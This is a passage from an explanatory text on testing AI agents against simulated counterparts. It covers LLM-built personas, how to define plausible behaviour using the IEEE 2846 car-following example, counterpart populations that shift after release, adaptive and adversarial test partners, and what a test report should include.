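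On a personality questionnaire not used in the search, 100 simulated people covered 62.9 percent of the range of answers from 1,000 real people, while a set based on US population statistics covered 51.5 percent. The extra variety did not come from absurd characters, since 98 percent of the simulated people stayed within the human range. The search took about three days and 25 million calls to a language model, but the finished program can generate new populations with little computation.

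Questionnaire answers are only indirect evidence of how a simulated customer would treat an agent, so the researchers also simulated a conversation after a distracted driver damaged the simulated person's car. People written by the other methods stayed polite and cooperative, while the new program's people varied more and sometimes got angry.

### What counts as plausible

A search for the worst case needs a limit on what counterparts can do, and "plausible" can mean several things. Suppose a test car follows another car, both at 30 meters per second. The car ahead brakes at *b* meters per second squared. The test car reacts after one second and brakes at 6. When *b* is at least 6, the gap it needs is:

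gap = 30 + 30²/(2 × 6) − 30²/(2b) = 105 − 450/b

The hypothetical braking limits below show how much the definition matters:

| Meaning of "plausible" | Hardest braking allowed | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| Observed in the recordings | 6 | 30 m |
| Reasonably foreseeable | 8 | 49 m |
| Physically possible | 10 | 60 m |

A car that keeps a 40-meter gap passes under the first definition and fails under the other two.

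Limits based on recordings have clear evidence behind them, but emergencies are rare, so a larger set of recordings would probably contain harder braking. Physical limits allow every possible maneuver, including deliberate ramming, but a car that prepared for all of them could hardly move in traffic.

A fourth option is to require the counterparts to behave rationally, as Lauffer and colleagues did in the kitchen. This doesn't set a single braking limit, because the right response depends on what the driver sees. Braking as hard as possible is rational if a child runs into the road, but not if the road is clear. The rule also excludes mistakes, which a safe car has to allow for.

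The engineering association IEEE uses "reasonably foreseeable" in its standard 2846-2022. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) describes a minimum set of assumptions about how pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles may move in common driving situations. The aim is to help automated cars drive safely without restricting them unnecessarily. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) applied the standard's method to recorded driving. For the car-following example, the steps would be:

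1. **Define the situation.** One car follows another in the same lane.
2. **List the relevant kinds of motion.** These include the speed and braking of the car ahead.
3. **Decide which ones affect safety.** Hard braking by the car ahead does.
4. **Set a limit.** The car ahead will brake at no more than 8 meters per second squared.

The last step is the difficult one. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, describes ways to choose the limits, update them as a situation develops and check them. Certad and colleagues took their limits from the recordings, so in practice what counts as "foreseeable" can depend heavily on what was observed.

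The standard is for safety models, which a car may use to decide how to drive, so testers should adopt it with care. If the car's designers and testers both assume a limit of 8, the test can't reveal that the limit is too low. IEEE's working group warns that following the companion document doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system. The list of foreseeable behavior also changes. According to an IEEE status report (2024), the group was preparing an amendment with more situations and types of road user, which IEEE now lists as 2846a-2025.

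### When counterparts change after release

Even a perfect sample goes out of date, partly because people and rival agents react to the new agent. If D_t(c) is the share of counterparts of type *c* at time *t*, the agent's average score at that time is:

Σ_c D_t(c) · U(a, c)

A test before release can use only the shares of each type of counterpart at that time, D₀. Later shares depend partly on the agent, since an agent that is easy to cheat will attract cheats.

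In the customer-service example, let *s* be the share of deceptive customers. Agent A's lead over agent B is 0.15 − 0.65s, so B overtakes A when *s* passes 23 percent. If word of A's weakness spreads and the share doubles every month from 1 percent, it reaches 32 percent after five months. A's average is then 0.68 and B's would be 0.73. The original test correctly measured A's performance at release, but its result is out of date because A's weakness attracted more deceptive customers.

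KataGo's opponents changed in a similar way after researchers published the cyclic attack. Changes can also have other causes. Leibo and colleagues point out that a carmaker's share of vehicles on the road could change from one day to the next if a competitor recalls its cars. Some changes help the agent. For example, people in the kitchen study seemed to learn the self-play agents' habits and work around them.

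The tester can resample periodically by collecting recent interactions, estimating the new shares and adding any new types. If deceptive customers rise from 1 to 3 percent, a sample of 1,000 conversations will contain about 30 of them instead of 10, which is easy to notice. Changes in rare types require much larger samples. If a type doubles from 1 to 2 in 10,000, even 100,000 conversations will contain only about 20 instead of 10. Someone also has to classify the conversations and build counterparts from them, and these simulated users will again differ from real people. Resampling also finds a new trick only after someone has used it in a real interaction, so it can't protect the first victims.

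Replacing the counterparts makes it harder to compare results over time. If a new version of the agent scores higher with a new set of counterparts, either the agent or the set may be responsible. The tester can separate the two effects by also running the new version with the old set and the old version with the new set, which roughly doubles the amount of testing.

Another option is to use **counterparts that adapt during the test**. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) switches the partner's policy halfway through an episode, so the agent has to notice the change. *ConventionPlay* (2026) trains some test partners to respond well to several conventions, so the agent has to experiment to learn which ones its partner can follow. These tests are repeatable because every agent faces the same partners and the same rules for adapting, but they include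 only the kinds of change the designers built in.

**Retraining an adversary against each new version of the agent** can reveal changes that nobody planned for. However, it takes a lot of compute, as nine rounds of alternately retraining KataGo and its adversary showed. Each agent also faces a different adversary, so scores are comparable only if the adversaries had similar amounts of training, and even then chance affects the scores.

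Contests are an easier way to include rival agents. In the Concordia contest, the five best entries became counterparts in the final stage. An agent's result then depends on which other agents were entered, and these may have had different aims from the rivals it will meet in the real world.

### What a test report should state

A report should give a separate score for each type of counterpart. If the mix of customers changes, readers can then calculate a new average without repeating the test. They also need to know how the tester created the counterparts and whether the developer had seen them before. This is what a report on the hypothetical agent A might include:

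| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Who the counterparts were | Patient, hurried and deceptive customers, all played by one language model; its version and instructions are in an appendix |
| How the tester checked them | Two reviewers read every conversation and reran 12 in which the customer broke its instructions |
| Earlier contact with the agent | The developer trained the agent with patient and hurried customers but not deceptive ones |
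| Result for each type | 90%, 90% and 20% in 100 conversations each; the 95% interval for deceptive customers is 13% to 29% |
| Best known result with the same counterparts | 90% with patient and hurried customers (agent A) and 70% with deceptive ones (agent B) |
| Weights and their source | 80%, 19% and 1%, from 10,000 conversations in October 2026 |
| What the tester left out, and why | Customers who never reply, because no agent could help them |
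| Whether counterparts adapted | They responded within a conversation but did not learn from earlier ones |
| When to test again | After six months, or sooner if deceptive customers exceed 3% |
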